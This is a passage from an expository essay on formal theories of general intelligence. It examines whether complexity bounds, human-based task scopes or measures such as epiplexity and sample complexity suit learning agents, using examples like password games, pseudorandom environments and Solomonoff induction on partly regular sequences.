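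Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for *superhuman adaptable intelligence* instead. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They don't define "useful", so their goal also needs some restriction on tasks, which they have yet to supply.

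Without the count, the case that humans are specialised depends on their weakness at particular tasks, such as chess. These weaknesses tell us something about humans, but they don't show that humans need simple environments.

### Which environments suit humans

The rules of chess fit on a page, yet people play it much worse than computers do. Goldfeder and colleagues connect this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, and vice versa. They think evolution made people good at whatever mattered for survival, whether or not it was simple.

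People can also learn things that have no short description. A teacher may match names to several hundred faces, and anyone fluent in a language has learned what thousands of words mean. Most of these pairings are arbitrary, so the learner has in effect memorised a long table. People learn them because they meet the same faces and words repeatedly.

LeCun's interview includes a thought experiment in which simplicity also differs from what humans can handle. He imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that permanently shuffles its million fibres. He is certain that the child would never learn to see normally. Neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, so they depend on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points in the world.

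If a child's cortex couldn't undo a random shuffle of a million fibres, the reason would probably be that the shuffle destroys locality, which is a structural condition, rather than that the shuffle is complex. A random shuffle of that size takes about 18.5 million bits to describe, but a short program could produce one that destroys locality just as thoroughly, and the child would presumably be no better at undoing it.

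Nobody has done this experiment, and LeCun may be too confident. Nearby points in a scene tend to be similarly bright, so a learner could compare the fibres' signals and gradually work out which fibres carry signals from nearby points. The image networks in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments also worked without locality. If the brain could reconstruct the layout like this, it could recover from the random shuffle as easily as from the one with the short program. Whether or not the brain can do this, the length of the shuffle's description would make little difference.

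So a theorist who wants the scope of a theory to match human abilities should specify human tasks directly instead of using a complexity bound or weighting. The AI researcher François Chollet took this approach in 2019. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising to those tasks. His scope is centred on humans, and he lists the knowledge he thinks is innate in them, including basic ideas about objects, goals, numbers and geometry. A test that relies on only this knowledge can compare humans and machines on similar terms.

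Chollet's definition solves one problem that complexity weighting was meant to solve. In the toy keypad example, the environment with the code got almost no weight, so the specialist could not win. Chollet could give that environment full weight, because his definition attributes the specialist's success to built-in knowledge, not intelligence. An examiner can therefore reward flexibility without discounting complex environments.

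Listing the innate knowledge also fixes the examiner's information vantage point, although another examiner could reasonably choose a different one. Chollet says that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. Their objection is mostly to the word "general". A more serious problem is that a human scope gives no way to assess an agent that is very bad with objects and numbers but learns quickly in some environment that would baffle humans.

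### One general ability or many narrow ones

A single restriction on environments makes the most sense if general intelligence is a single ability. The exploratory essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* calls intelligence *compact* if one efficient method works for the whole range of real-world problems, and an *ensemble* if an agent combines many narrow methods, possibly generating new ones as it needs them.

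The essay argues, mainly from evidence about face recognition, that human intelligence is closer to an ensemble. Damage to one region of an adult's visual cortex can cause prosopagnosia, in which the person can't tell faces apart but can still tell objects apart. In very rare cases, people can distinguish faces but not objects. So the brain can't simply use its machinery for recognising objects to recognise faces.

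Face recognition also becomes narrower during infancy. At six months, babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human faces, but by nine months they are better with human ones. Other researchers tested white babies on faces from four racial groups. At three months the babies recognised familiar faces from every group, at six months only white and Chinese faces, and at nine months only white ones. According to the essay, a fully general method for recognising faces wouldn't narrow like this.

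The essay also presents opposing evidence. In people born blind, the visual cortex is used for other tasks, such as reading Braille, which suggests that a region's function depends heavily on the signals it receives. The narrowing in babies is also compatible with this, because they begin with a broad ability that becomes specialised for the faces they see. The essay takes these findings from a lecture and an encyclopaedia article, so they are better as illustrations than as a test of either hypothesis.

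A commenter on the essay suggests distinguishing a fixed set of skills from a general process that builds specialised skills as new tasks arise. Such a process would explain both why adults have separate machinery for faces and why the visual cortex can learn to process Braille. The essay's author replies that this is mostly what the ensemble hypothesis was supposed to mean.

The essay also speculates that humans are ensembles because reality doesn't have enough structure for one method to exploit, though it acknowledges that evolution might have started with an ensemble and had no way to switch. The commenter raises another objection, using the analogy of a search for high ground. One landscape is a broad hill covered in random bumps, and another is a flat plain with a hundred tall, thin spires. The plain has plenty of structure to exploit, but a climber has to find each spire separately.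 An agent might likewise need many narrow skills because the world's structure is scattered, even if there is a lot of it.

If a general process builds people's narrow skills, the relevant restriction on environments is whatever that process needs. Among other things, it seems to need similar tasks to recur often enough for practice to help. An environment can meet this condition without being simple, as when someone has to learn a long, arbitrary list of names and faces. It can also have a short description and still fail the condition because it never presents a similar task twice.

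### Whether one species can set the limits

If humans are the standard example of general intelligence, any theory that rates them as unintelligent is probably wrong. A theory should therefore include many environments in which people do well, but even a complete account of human abilities wouldn't justify excluding environments beyond those abilities. Similarly, birds were once the standard example of flight, but a theory that covered only flapping wings would have left out aeroplanes.

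A theory of general intelligence can include environments where humans fail and still count humans as intelligent. Humans would lose points in those environments, but every other finite agent would lose points in some environments too, and a theory can rank agents even when none is perfect.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, accepts that humans are our only example of general intelligence, and proposes counting a property as a requirement only if every general intelligence would need it. The visual cortex's reliance on neighbouring fibres would fail this test, because another learner could do without it. The need for some kind of structure passes, but only because the counting arguments apply to all finite learners, and those arguments do not depend on evidence from human psychology.

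It's also unclear which human limits a theorist should use. Bakshi says human intelligence has both an individual and a civilisational form. Hassabis's examples, science and the 747, are the work of many people over several generations, whereas LeCun's count concerns a single brain. Few people could memorise 10,000 random phone numbers, but anyone with a phone book can call every household in the town, and anyone with a chess program can beat Carlsen. A scope based on human abilities would have to specify which tools people may use, and it would grow whenever they invented a better one.

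In a 2026 *Nature* commentary, described by Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that some AI systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards, and that people overlook this partly because of anthropocentric bias. If they are right, theorists have an example of general intelligence besides humans, with different strengths and weaknesses, and a range of environments based on human abilities would leave out some of what it can do.

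## Why a short description does not make an environment learnable

Even if some argument justified a complexity bound, so that every environment an agent could meet had a short program, the agent might still do badly in most of them. A complexity bound limits how many bits it takes to describe an environment, but that number is a poor guide to how long an agent needs to learn it.

### The password

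In one environment with a short description, an agent enters a 20-bit code each round. One code earns a point and the others earn nothing. A program for this environment needs 20 bits for the right code and a short fixed part that compares the agent's entry with it. There are 1,048,576 possible codes, and each wrong guess eliminates only one, so an agent that never repeats a guess needs about half a million guesses on average, whatever order it tries them in.

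Each extra bit in the code makes the environment's description one bit longer but doubles the time needed to guess the code. A 100-bit code is shorter than the phrase "Text of Hamlet", but a machine making a billion guesses a second would take about 20 trillion years on average to find it. The environment's program would still be far shorter than the lowest estimate for the laws of physics.

This environment has no trap, because the agent can always guess again. Once it finds the code, it can enter that code every round from then on. As the agent's lifetime grows, its average regret shrinks to zero, so the million environments with 20-bit codes form a learnable class. But an agent that lives for only a thousand rounds will probably not find the code.

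Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, use a game of this kind to show that learning by acting is much harder than learning by predicting. The maximum number of errors Solomonoff induction can make grows only in proportion to the length of the rule, because each wrong prediction discredits hypotheses that carried a large share of the total weight, but a wrong guess in the password game rules out only one of a million codes.

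The agent's difficulty comes from the feedback, which a few lines of code can change. The table compares three versions of the game whose programs have almost the same length.

| Feedback after each guess | Guesses for a 20-bit code | Guesses for a 40-bit code |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | about 524,000 on average | about 550 billion on average |
| Right, too high or too low | at most 21 | at most 41 |
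| Every bit marked right or wrong | at most 2 | at most 2 |

Complexity weighting doesn't make the password games negligible. Each extra bit in the code halves the weight of each game but doubles the number of possible codes, so the combined weight of all games with codes of a given length stays the same as the codes get longer, apart from a few bits for specifying the length. If the games give reward only during the first thousand rounds, an agent that starts without the code will miss almost all of it when the codes are long.

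### How learning time grows with the number of environments

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) study a more general case in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*. An agent knows that its environment is one of N possible environments of any kind. They count the rounds in which the agent's policy is noticeably worse than the best one, and look for an upper bound on this number that holds with high probability in all N environments. This bound is the agent's *sample complexity*.

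Their algorithm keeps a list of the environments that are still plausible. If two of them disagree enough about how much reward some policy would earn, the algorithm follows that policy for a while and compares the actual reward with both predictions. It strikes an environment off the list once the predictions have been wrong by too much in total. When the remaining environments agree, it acts on what they have in common. The number of bad rounds is at most roughly

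N / (ε²(1 − γ)³),

times a constant and some logarithmic factors. Here ε is the smallest shortfall that counts as noticeable, and γ is the factor by which later rewards shrink each round, so the agent plans about 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead. Halving ε quadruples the limit, and planning twice as far ahead multiplies it by eight. Doubling N slightly more than doubles it.

For some sets of N environments, no algorithm can do much better. Lattimore and colleagues show this with an environment that offers N actions, one of which is slightly better than the rest. The agent is like a gambler facing N slot machines who knows that one of them pays a little more often. The gambler learns nothing about the other machines by playing one, so he has to try nearly all of them many times. The resulting lower limit matches the upper one except for the logarithmic factors.

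A complexity bound of k bits admits up to about 2^k environments, so the number of bad rounds this guarantee allows doubles with every extra bit. At 16,000 bits, it allows more than 10^4,800. A better proof couldn't lower that number much, because the complexity bound also admits the password games. If the fixed part of these games takes c bits, a bound of k bits admits about 2^(k−c) codes of the same length, and an agent has to try half of them on average.

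But counting environments can also make learning look harder than it is. Lattimore and colleagues note that for Markov decision processes with a finite number of states, their general limit on learning time grows exponentially with the number of states, whereas algorithms designed for these environments need time that grows at most with the square of that number. Learning about one state rules out a large share of the possible environments.

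For example, suppose a building has 1,024 rooms with two doors out of each, and each door leads to a randomly chosen room. A map of the building takes about 20,000 bits. If an agent can get from any room to any other, it will know the whole map once it has gone through all 2,048 doors. It will finish long before an agent looking for a 20-bit password.

Lattimore and colleagues extend their result to infinite sets of environments that can be divided into finitely many groups, where any given policy earns nearly the same reward in every environment in a group. N is then the number of groups. The set of all computable environments can't be divided this way, and no finite limit holds for it.

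All these limits count only the agent's actions. The algorithm may need an enormous amount of computation to choose each one.

### Short programs that look like noise

An agent's observations can contain enough information to identify its environment even when the agent cannot work out what they imply, and cryptographers deliberately construct such cases.

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one. A common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. No efficient algorithm must be able to tell the generator's output from coin tosses noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent condition, that no efficient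 algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing.

Suppose an environment generates bits from a 256-bit seed with a pseudorandom generator, and gives the agent a point each time it correctly predicts the next bit. The environment's program contains the generator and the seed, perhaps a few thousand bits. A policy that contains the seed scores a point every round, but an efficient learner averages half a point. The learner's regret is the same as against the patternless table with a million entries, which takes about a million bits to describe.

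With unlimited computing power, the agent would learn this environment almost immediately. It could run the generator on all 2^256 seeds, and after about 300 bits of output, probably only one seed would still fit. The agent therefore lacks only computing power, whereas in the password game it lacks information that no amount of computing power can supply.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography also assumes that one-way functions exist.

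Multiplying large prime numbers seems to be a one-way function, and it can be used to build an environment that needs no secret seed. Each round, the environment multiplies two random thousand-digit primes, shows the agent the product and gives it a point for finding the factors. The environment's program is short. A policy that tries dividing the product by every smaller number in turn is also short and would always succeed given enough time, but finding the first factor would take far longer than the age of the universe. No known method would let an ordinary computer factor the product in a reasonable time.

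### Rules that an agent has to run

Some simple rules have unpredictable results even though nobody designed them to conceal information. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find its result is to run it step by step. His best-known examples come from elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and at every step a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify the rule.

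Finzi and colleagues gave language models random rows of 64 cells and trained them to predict what each row would look like 48 steps later. They compared three rules:

- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the original row has simply moved 48 places to the right, and the models soon learned to predict it.
- Under rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1 or if at least one of the other two cells is 1, but not if both are true. The models made no progress.
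- Under rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, the models kept improving slowly as they got more training.

All three rules take eight bits, so the length of the description can't explain the difference.

Some feasible agents could still predict Rule 30. Anyone who knows the rule can calculate the answer by updating 3,072 cells, and an agent that thought of testing all 256 rules would soon find the right one. The models probably failed because they do only a limited amount of computation for each answer. When Finzi and colleagues reduced the number of steps to eight, a model predicted the final row as well as possible, but it did worse at working backwards to the starting row.

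An irreducible rule is a problem for an agent with less computing time than the environment, but an agent with more can run the rule itself. A pseudorandom generator is harder to learn, because even learners with far more time than the generator uses cannot predict its output.

### What happens in the long run

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether any policy eventually does as well as possible in every computable environment. For simplicity, they considered only deterministic environments. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in each environment, the future reward it can expect approaches the best achievable from its current position. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the shortfall, averaged over time, approaches zero, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

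No computable policy meets even the weak standard. The proof applies the idea behind Putnam's argument to actions. If an agent has two buttons, the environment can run the policy's program to predict which one the agent will press, and give a point only for the other. The agent never gets a point, although it could have got one every round.

The program for this environment consists of the policy's program and a few extra lines. So if an agent's program is clearly shorter than the complexity bound, there is an environment within the bound in which the agent fails completely. Kosoy and Appel note that under complexity weighting, an agent's own Kolmogorov complexity similarly limits how intelligent it can be.

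Non-computable policies can escape this argument, but they still have to explore. Suppose the button "up" always gives half a point and "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down" presses, because it loses reward during them. But another environment looks the same to this agent, except that from some point on, six presses of "down" in a row unlock a full point every round for ever. (Six is enough if the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.95 each round.) The agent never makes those six presses, so it never discovers the larger reward. Therefore no policy of the kind Lattimore and Hutter consider is strongly optimal, at least if the agent's discounting of future rewards is computable.

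The agent could instead test "down" at longer and longer intervals. It would lose a substantial amount at the start of each test, so it wouldn't be strongly optimal, but its average shortfall would shrink to zero. Lattimore and Hutter use this idea to construct a weakly optimal policy for agents that discount future rewards by a constant factor per step, though no computer can run that policy.

It fails for some ways of discounting. If a reward in round k counts for 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the remaining value always lies beyond twice the agent's current age. An agent that has lived for a thousand rounds may have to press "down" for another thousand to find out whether doing so unlocks anything. Tests that long never become a negligible part of its life, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that no policy is even weakly optimal with this discounting.

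Their result about strong optimality covers only deterministic policies. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) point out that an agent that makes random choices can let its chance of exploring shrink to zero and still explore infinitely often. For example, if it starts a short test in round t with probability 1/t, the tests never stop, but the expected loss of reward from testing in any late round is tiny. Their agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. They prove that Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as it doesn't become more and more farsighted. But Inq weights environments by their Kolmogorov complexity, so no computer can run it either.

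A hard complexity bound helps in principle, because it leaves a finite number of environments. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) describes an agent that eventually acts optimally in any finite class. The agent is optimistic, meaning that it acts on the most favourable hypothesis that still fits its observations. In the password game, it would enter one code after another until one earned a reward, which can take 2^k rounds. This doesn't contradict the argument about the two buttons, because the agent needs to know which environments are in the class, and that information makes its program long.

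An agent can meet either the weak or the strong standard even after walking into a trap, as BayesExp can with the weak one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that agents that meet either standard are likely to end up in a trap, because an agent that can't rule out any computable environment has to keep trying everything. They assume that no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward for ever, and prove that the agent will then almost certainly either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so.

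### Counting the environment's running time

An obvious fix is to count a program's running time as well as its length. Leonid Levin's measure Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the length in bits. A 100-bit program that takes 2^40 steps, or about a trillion, has a Kt of at most 140 bits. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* similarly gives less weight to data that take longer to compute.

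A limit on Levin's Kt excludes environments whose programs are short but extremely slow, such as an irreducible process that runs for 2^1,000 steps between observations. It doesn't exclude any of the examples that feasible agents failed on. The password environment only has to compare two codes, a pseudorandom generator is fast by definition, and a computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in well under a second. Finzi and colleagues note that the output of a pseudorandom generator still has low Kt. Kt counts the environment's computing time, but these environments are difficult because of the time or the number of guesses the learner needs.

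A time limit does not automatically rule out the environment that rewards pressing the opposite button, either. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that the rival in Putnam's argument takes only about as long to run as the predictor it beats. A learner can add this rival to the methods it considers, but the resulting learner is slower and has a new rival.

So the limit helps only if the agent has much more computing time than the environments. This excludes some realistic situations, such as a game against an equally fast opponent who has a copy of the agent's program.

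### Measuring difficulty by the policies that succeed

In *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, Hernández-Orallo (2013) treats an environment as easy if many simple policies do well in it and as difficult otherwise. He estimates a policy's complexity by writing it as a program in a special language and compressing the program. Legg and Hutter had already drawn a similar distinction between complexity and difficulty, but they still weighted environments by complexity.

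This measure gives sensible results in the password game. If the agent has only one guess, a successful policy must contain the whole 20-bit code. If it has a thousand guesses, the policy needs only about 10 bits to specify which thousand codes to try. With over a million guesses, a policy that tries every code in order is enough. If the game reports "too high" or "too low" after each guess, it is easy with only 21 guesses, because a short policy can keep halving the range.

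A limit on policy complexity also allows environments that a limit on environment complexity would exclude. The building with 1,024 rooms is easy because a short policy can explore it and draw a map. The limit on policy complexity does exclude environments that require a lot of information the agent has no chance to collect, such as a test with a thousand arbitrary answers and one attempt at each.

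But measuring difficulty by policy length alone ignores computing time. By that measure, the environment with the prime factors is easy, because a policy that tries every divisor is short. Counting the policy's running time would correct this, but not the case of the pseudorandom generator. There, a policy that contains the generator and the right seed is both fast and fairly short, but the agent has difficulty finding it.

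A low enough limit would make the search feasible. An agent that could test a quadrillion policies one by one would get through nearly all those of up to 50 bits. But 50 bits is about six characters of text, and few useful policies are that short in any ordinary language. A higher limit lets in seeds and passwords that nobody could find. Which longer policies an agent can find depends on how much its observations guide the search.

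### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues define two measures of a data source for a learner with limited computing time. For a given source and time limit, they consider all programs that can both calculate the probability of the data and generate similar data within the limit. Each program gives a two-part description, consisting of the program itself and the data encoded using the program's probabilities. They choose the program that minimizes the expected total length. The length of this program is the source's *epiplexity*, and the expected length of the encoded data is its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure that a limited learner can find, and time-bounded entropy is meant to capture what still looks random to that learner.

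A million tosses of a fair coin have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give each bit a probability of one half. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. A million bits from a pseudorandom generator with a random 256-bit seed have a Kolmogorov complexity of at most a few thousand bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for efficient learners, such a generator's output has nearly as much entropy as coin tosses and almost no epiplexity. By their measure the output is noise, which is how it looks to any such learner without the seed.

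Epiplexity is estimated by training a neural network and recording how far its errors fall and how long this takes. If the errors fall immediately or not at all, the network has learned little from the data, but if they keep falling for a long time, it has learned a lot. By this method, rule 15 has little epiplexity or entropy, rule 30 has a lot of entropy and hardly any epiplexity, and rule 54 has a lot of epiplexity and some entropy. The estimates depend on what the network can learn, and an agent that tried all 256 rules would find nothing random in rule 30.

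A limited learner can also find far more structure in an environment than its short description suggests. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short, but the trained network takes up megabytes. A player with unlimited time could calculate the best move from the rules alone, but one with limited time needs to know about openings, tactics and the value of the pieces. A complexity bound counts only the rules, so it greatly understates how much there is to learn.

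A theorist could therefore require environments to have a minimum amount of epiplexity. This would exclude coin tosses, pseudorandom sequences, and environments too trivial to teach an agent anything. But the theory behind the measure is still limited. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data, which is much slower than the growth they estimate for some natural data. They also warn that the structure a learner finds may be useless for a particular task.

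For a theory of agents, a bigger limitation is that epiplexity describes data that don't depend on the learner's actions. In the password game, an agent that hasn't found the code sees only a long series of zeros. A very short program predicts them almost perfectly, so they have hardly any epiplexity or entropy, just like the rewards in an environment where the reward is always zero.

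## Whether intelligence is possible in environments with no short description

The password games have short programs, yet agents do badly in them unless they already know the code. Conversely, a very simple agent can do well in some environments that have no finite description.

When people say that an environment is too complex to describe, they may mean any of three things:

- No agent can predict or control anything in it.
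- The whole is incompressible, but parts of it are regular.
- It is too large for any model the agent can hold. It may still have a short description, even though the agent can't store the details it would need to predict what comes next.

Intelligence makes no difference in an environment like an infinite patternless table, so a theory loses nothing by leaving such environments out. It is harder to justify leaving out environments with regular parts, or environments that are simply bigger than the agent.

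### A half-regular environment

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, describe a sequence in which every bit in an even position repeats the bit before it, while the bits in odd positions can be anything:

00 11 00 00 11 …

They remark that any child would quickly learn to predict the even bits. Suppose the odd bits come from a patternless table, and an agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. A full description of this environment has to include the table, so its complexity is infinite and any finite limit on complexity excludes it. The universal intelligence measure also excludes it, because it isn't computable.

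A short program can copy the even bits and guess the odd ones. Over 200,000 rounds, it gets all 100,000 even bits and about half of the odd ones right, for about 150,000 points. A policy that contains the table earns 200,000, but for almost every table, no short program does noticeably better than 150,000. Any particular program guesses more than 52% of the odd bits correctly for fewer than one in 5 × 10^34 of the possible tables, and there are only about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits. So for at least 19,999 in every 20,000 tables, none of those programs earns more than 152,000 points.

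It is less obvious that a general-purpose learner would find the pattern. Sterkenburg calls a predictor universally reliable if its probabilities converge to the correct ones on all computable patterns. Solomonoff induction is universally reliable, but the half-regular sequence as a whole is not computable, so the guarantee doesn't apply. According to Lattimore and colleagues, experts tried for six years to find out whether Solomonoff induction can learn the even bits.

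Whether Solomonoff induction learns to predict the even bits depends on whether its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 1. In the standard version they can add up to less, because some programs stop producing output and some probability is reserved for the sequence ending. Lattimore and colleagues prove that this version can fail on the even bits. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the probability of the correct even bit approaches 1, whatever the odd bits are. The same holds for any computable pattern within an otherwise arbitrary sequence.

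Their practical example is a program that learns to read characters from a series of images and labels. The rule connecting an image to its label may be fairly simple, but there may be no simple or even computable rule for which images appear.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, examine how fast this learning is. The error on each bit is the probability the learner gave to the wrong value. If a whole sequence has a 1,000-bit description, the errors add up to at most about 693, plus a constant. For a pattern within an arbitrary sequence, the total can grow without limit, though very slowly. The sum of the squared errors is bounded, so large errors must become rare. But the bound they prove grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program, and they don't know whether a much lower one exists.

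A better result holds for classification, where each label depends only on its input. If a program computes the labels within a fixed time limit, the bound on squared errors grows only as a power of that program's length. For example, a realistic model of which films exist might be enormously complex, but a learner telling black-and-white films from colour ones needs only the classifier, and the bound depends only on the classifier's complexity.

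### Limiting the competitors instead of the environment

Some other guarantees assume nothing about the data and hold even if an adversary chooses it. They instead limit the competitors that the learner has to match.

Ebtekar and colleagues start with a list of predictors. Each predictor ν gives a probability ν(x) to the whole sequence x, and its loss is log(1/ν(x)). With logarithms to base 2, a predictor loses one bit each time it gives the correct value a probability of 1/2, two bits for a probability of 1/4, and nothing for a probability of 1.

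The learner gives each predictor on the list a positive weight w, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and uses the weighted average of their probabilities. Call this mixture ξ. Since no term in the average is negative, the total is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x).

Dividing and taking logarithms gives the mixture's regret against ν:

log(1/ξ(x)) − log(1/ν(x)) = log(ν(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log(1/w).

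For example, suppose the mixture gives a weight of 1/1,024 to the predictor that copies the even bits and treats the odd ones as coin flips. On the first 1,000 bits of the half-regular sequence, this predictor loses 500 bits, one for each odd position, and the mixture loses at most 510. After a million bits, the mixture has still lost at most 10 bits more than the predictor.

If the even bits stop copying after a while, the copying predictor's loss becomes infinite, because it gave the new values a probability of zero. The mixture's loss stays finite if the list also includes a predictor that gives every sequence a nonzero probability. For example, a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin flip loses 1,000 bits on any sequence of 1,000 bits. If its weight is 1/4, the mixture loses at most 1,002 bits.

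However, log(1/w) can be large. In Solomonoff induction, a program's weight w roughly halves with every extra bit, so the guarantee allows a regret of about a million bits relative to a million-bit program. This makes it weak when the comparison is with specialised software that relies on a lot of background information.

Ebtekar and colleagues' main theorem replaces the length of a rival's program with the information it contains about the data. The learner is Solomonoff induction with access to a store of background information, which represents its information vantage point. For any rival and any data,

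learner's loss − rival's loss ≤ I(rival's code : data) + c.

The constant c depends only on the reference machine. I(rival's code : data) is the number of bits by which the rival's code would shorten the learner's description of the data.

If the learner could read the rival's code, it could run that code and do at most a constant worse than the rival. So the rival's lead is at most that constant plus what the learner would gain from reading the code.

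In the half-regular environment, a rival whose code contains the first 500 table entries leads by about 500 bits after 1,000 rounds. If the code instead contained 500 entries from an unrelated patternless table, it would be just as long but give the rival no advantage. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point with a rival whose code includes an endless supply of random bits. That code is infinitely long, so a bound based on its length would be useless, but it contains hardly any information about the data.

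They also prove that no program can create such information from nothing. If a 40-bit program generates rivals, perhaps using random numbers, the rivals' code will contain on average at most about 40 bits of information about the data beyond what is in the store. An engineer who wants to beat the learner by more than that has to find out something about the data that the learner can't look up.

Ebtekar and colleagues compare this theorem with a more traditional one that limits the environment. If a computable rule generates the data, no rival, computable or not, has an average lead over the learner greater than the rule's complexity, apart from a constant. That bound is useless for the half-regular environment, where the complexity is infinite. The main theorem still applies there, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will predict well.

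### Why acting is harder than predicting

The theorem applies only to the logarithmic loss, which lets an uncertain learner hedge. If the learner gives the correct value a probability of 0.49, it loses 1.03 bits, only slightly more than the 1 bit it would lose by giving each of the two values a probability of 0.5. But if it has to name a single value and earns a point only when it is right, the same slight misjudgement leads it to name the wrong value and earn nothing.

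Ebtekar and colleagues show that the theorem then fails on a sequence like Putnam's, in which the next bit is always the one the learner considers less likely. After 1,000 bits, the learner has made 1,000 mistakes. At least one of the two programs "always 0" and "always 1" has made at most 500, although neither contains any significant information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that this sequence would arise naturally, since producing it requires the learner's probabilities, which no computer can calculate exactly.

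Actions raise a further problem. An agent sees only the results of its own choices, so a small amount of information can make a large difference to its reward. With the two buttons that lead to heaven and hell, one bit determines whether the agent gets all the reward or none. In the password game, a rival that contains a 20-bit code starts scoring about half a million rounds before an agent that has to search for it. In such environments, a rival's lead in total reward can't be bounded by the amount of information it starts with.

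### An agent that keeps a short summary

Some guarantees for agents don't involve the environment's complexity. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) describes an agent that condenses its whole history into one of a limited number of states. A fixed rule updates the state after each action and observation. The agent keeps an estimate of the reward that will follow each action in each state, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate in its current state.

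The estimates start high and include a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience, so the agent tries each action before giving up on it. Its planning horizon also grows with the fifth root of time, reaching about ten steps after 100,000 time steps.

One example is a service station that serves one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service is free but has a 50% chance of finishing in each time step. Fast service always takes one step and costs 50 cents. Fewer customers arrive if any of the last dozen had a long wait. The agent's state records only whether a customer is present.

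Fast service at every step earns 50 cents a step in the long run, and slow service earns about 9 cents by Dong and colleagues' formulas. They compare their agent with two others that start with slow service. One estimates how often customers arrive and assumes that this rate won't change. The other does the same but occasionally tries fast service to see whether profits rise. Both stay with slow service, because occasional fast service doesn't repair the station's reputation. Dong and colleagues' own agent eventually learns that fast service brings in more customers, although its state contains no record of past waiting times.

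Dong and colleagues prove that the agent's regret against a rival policy after T steps is at most

(120√(SA log(2T²)) + 5τ) · T^(4/5) + 3ΔT,

plus terms that matter less as T grows. S is the number of states in the agent's summary and A is the number of actions. The *averaging time* τ measures how long it takes to assess the rival's long-run average reward. The *distortion* Δ measures how much the summary leaves out. It is the largest difference between the best achievable values of the same action after two histories that the agent summarises in the same way, over all planning horizons of at least τ.

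The complexity of the environment doesn't appear in the formula, and the environment can depend on its entire history. But the theorem does have conditions:

- The numbers of actions, observations and summary states are finite.
- The designer fixes the rule for updating the summary in advance.
- Every reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the summary, the action and the next observation.
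- From every possible history, the rival's expected average reward over T steps is within τ/T of the same long-run value.

The last condition rules out rivals that can't recover from the learner's mistakes. The service station meets it, because a dozen quick services restore its reputation after any history. The two-button example fails it, because no rival can earn heaven's rewards after the agent has gone to hell, so τ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

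The bound is also very loose. With two states and two actions, as in the service station, it stays above one point a step, the largest possible loss, for more than 10^16 steps. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that bounds like this one rarely predict how an agent will perform, and use theirs mainly to show which quantities matter.

The environment's complexity can also increase the distortion. In the half-regular environment, a summary with three states is enough: "expect a new bit", "copy a 0" and "copy a 1". If coin flips produce the odd bits, the distortion is zero, and the agent's average reward approaches the best possible. If a fixed table produces them, the best guess at an odd position depends on the table entry, which isn't in the summary. The distortion is then at least 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Yet the agent will do just as well against a typical table as against the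 coin. So the theorem's usefulness depends on whether we treat the unpredictable part as chance.

### Policies that succeed without a complete description

Kosoy has sketched a theorem that connects success in an infinitely complex environment with learning. Suppose an agent goes through an endless series of levels, each with a red door and a blue door. Level n lasts n days, and the agent opens one door a day. Only one door gives a reward in each level, and it stays the same throughout the level. A patternless table specifies the rewarding door for each level, so the environment has no finite description.

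A simple policy is to open the red door on the first day of each level and switch to blue if red gives no reward. The agent then loses at most one day per level. After 100 levels, 5,050 days have passed and the agent has lost at most 100 of them, or about 2%. After 1,000 levels, it has lost at most 0.2%. The share of the best possible reward that it misses approaches zero, although no program can list all the doors that give a reward.

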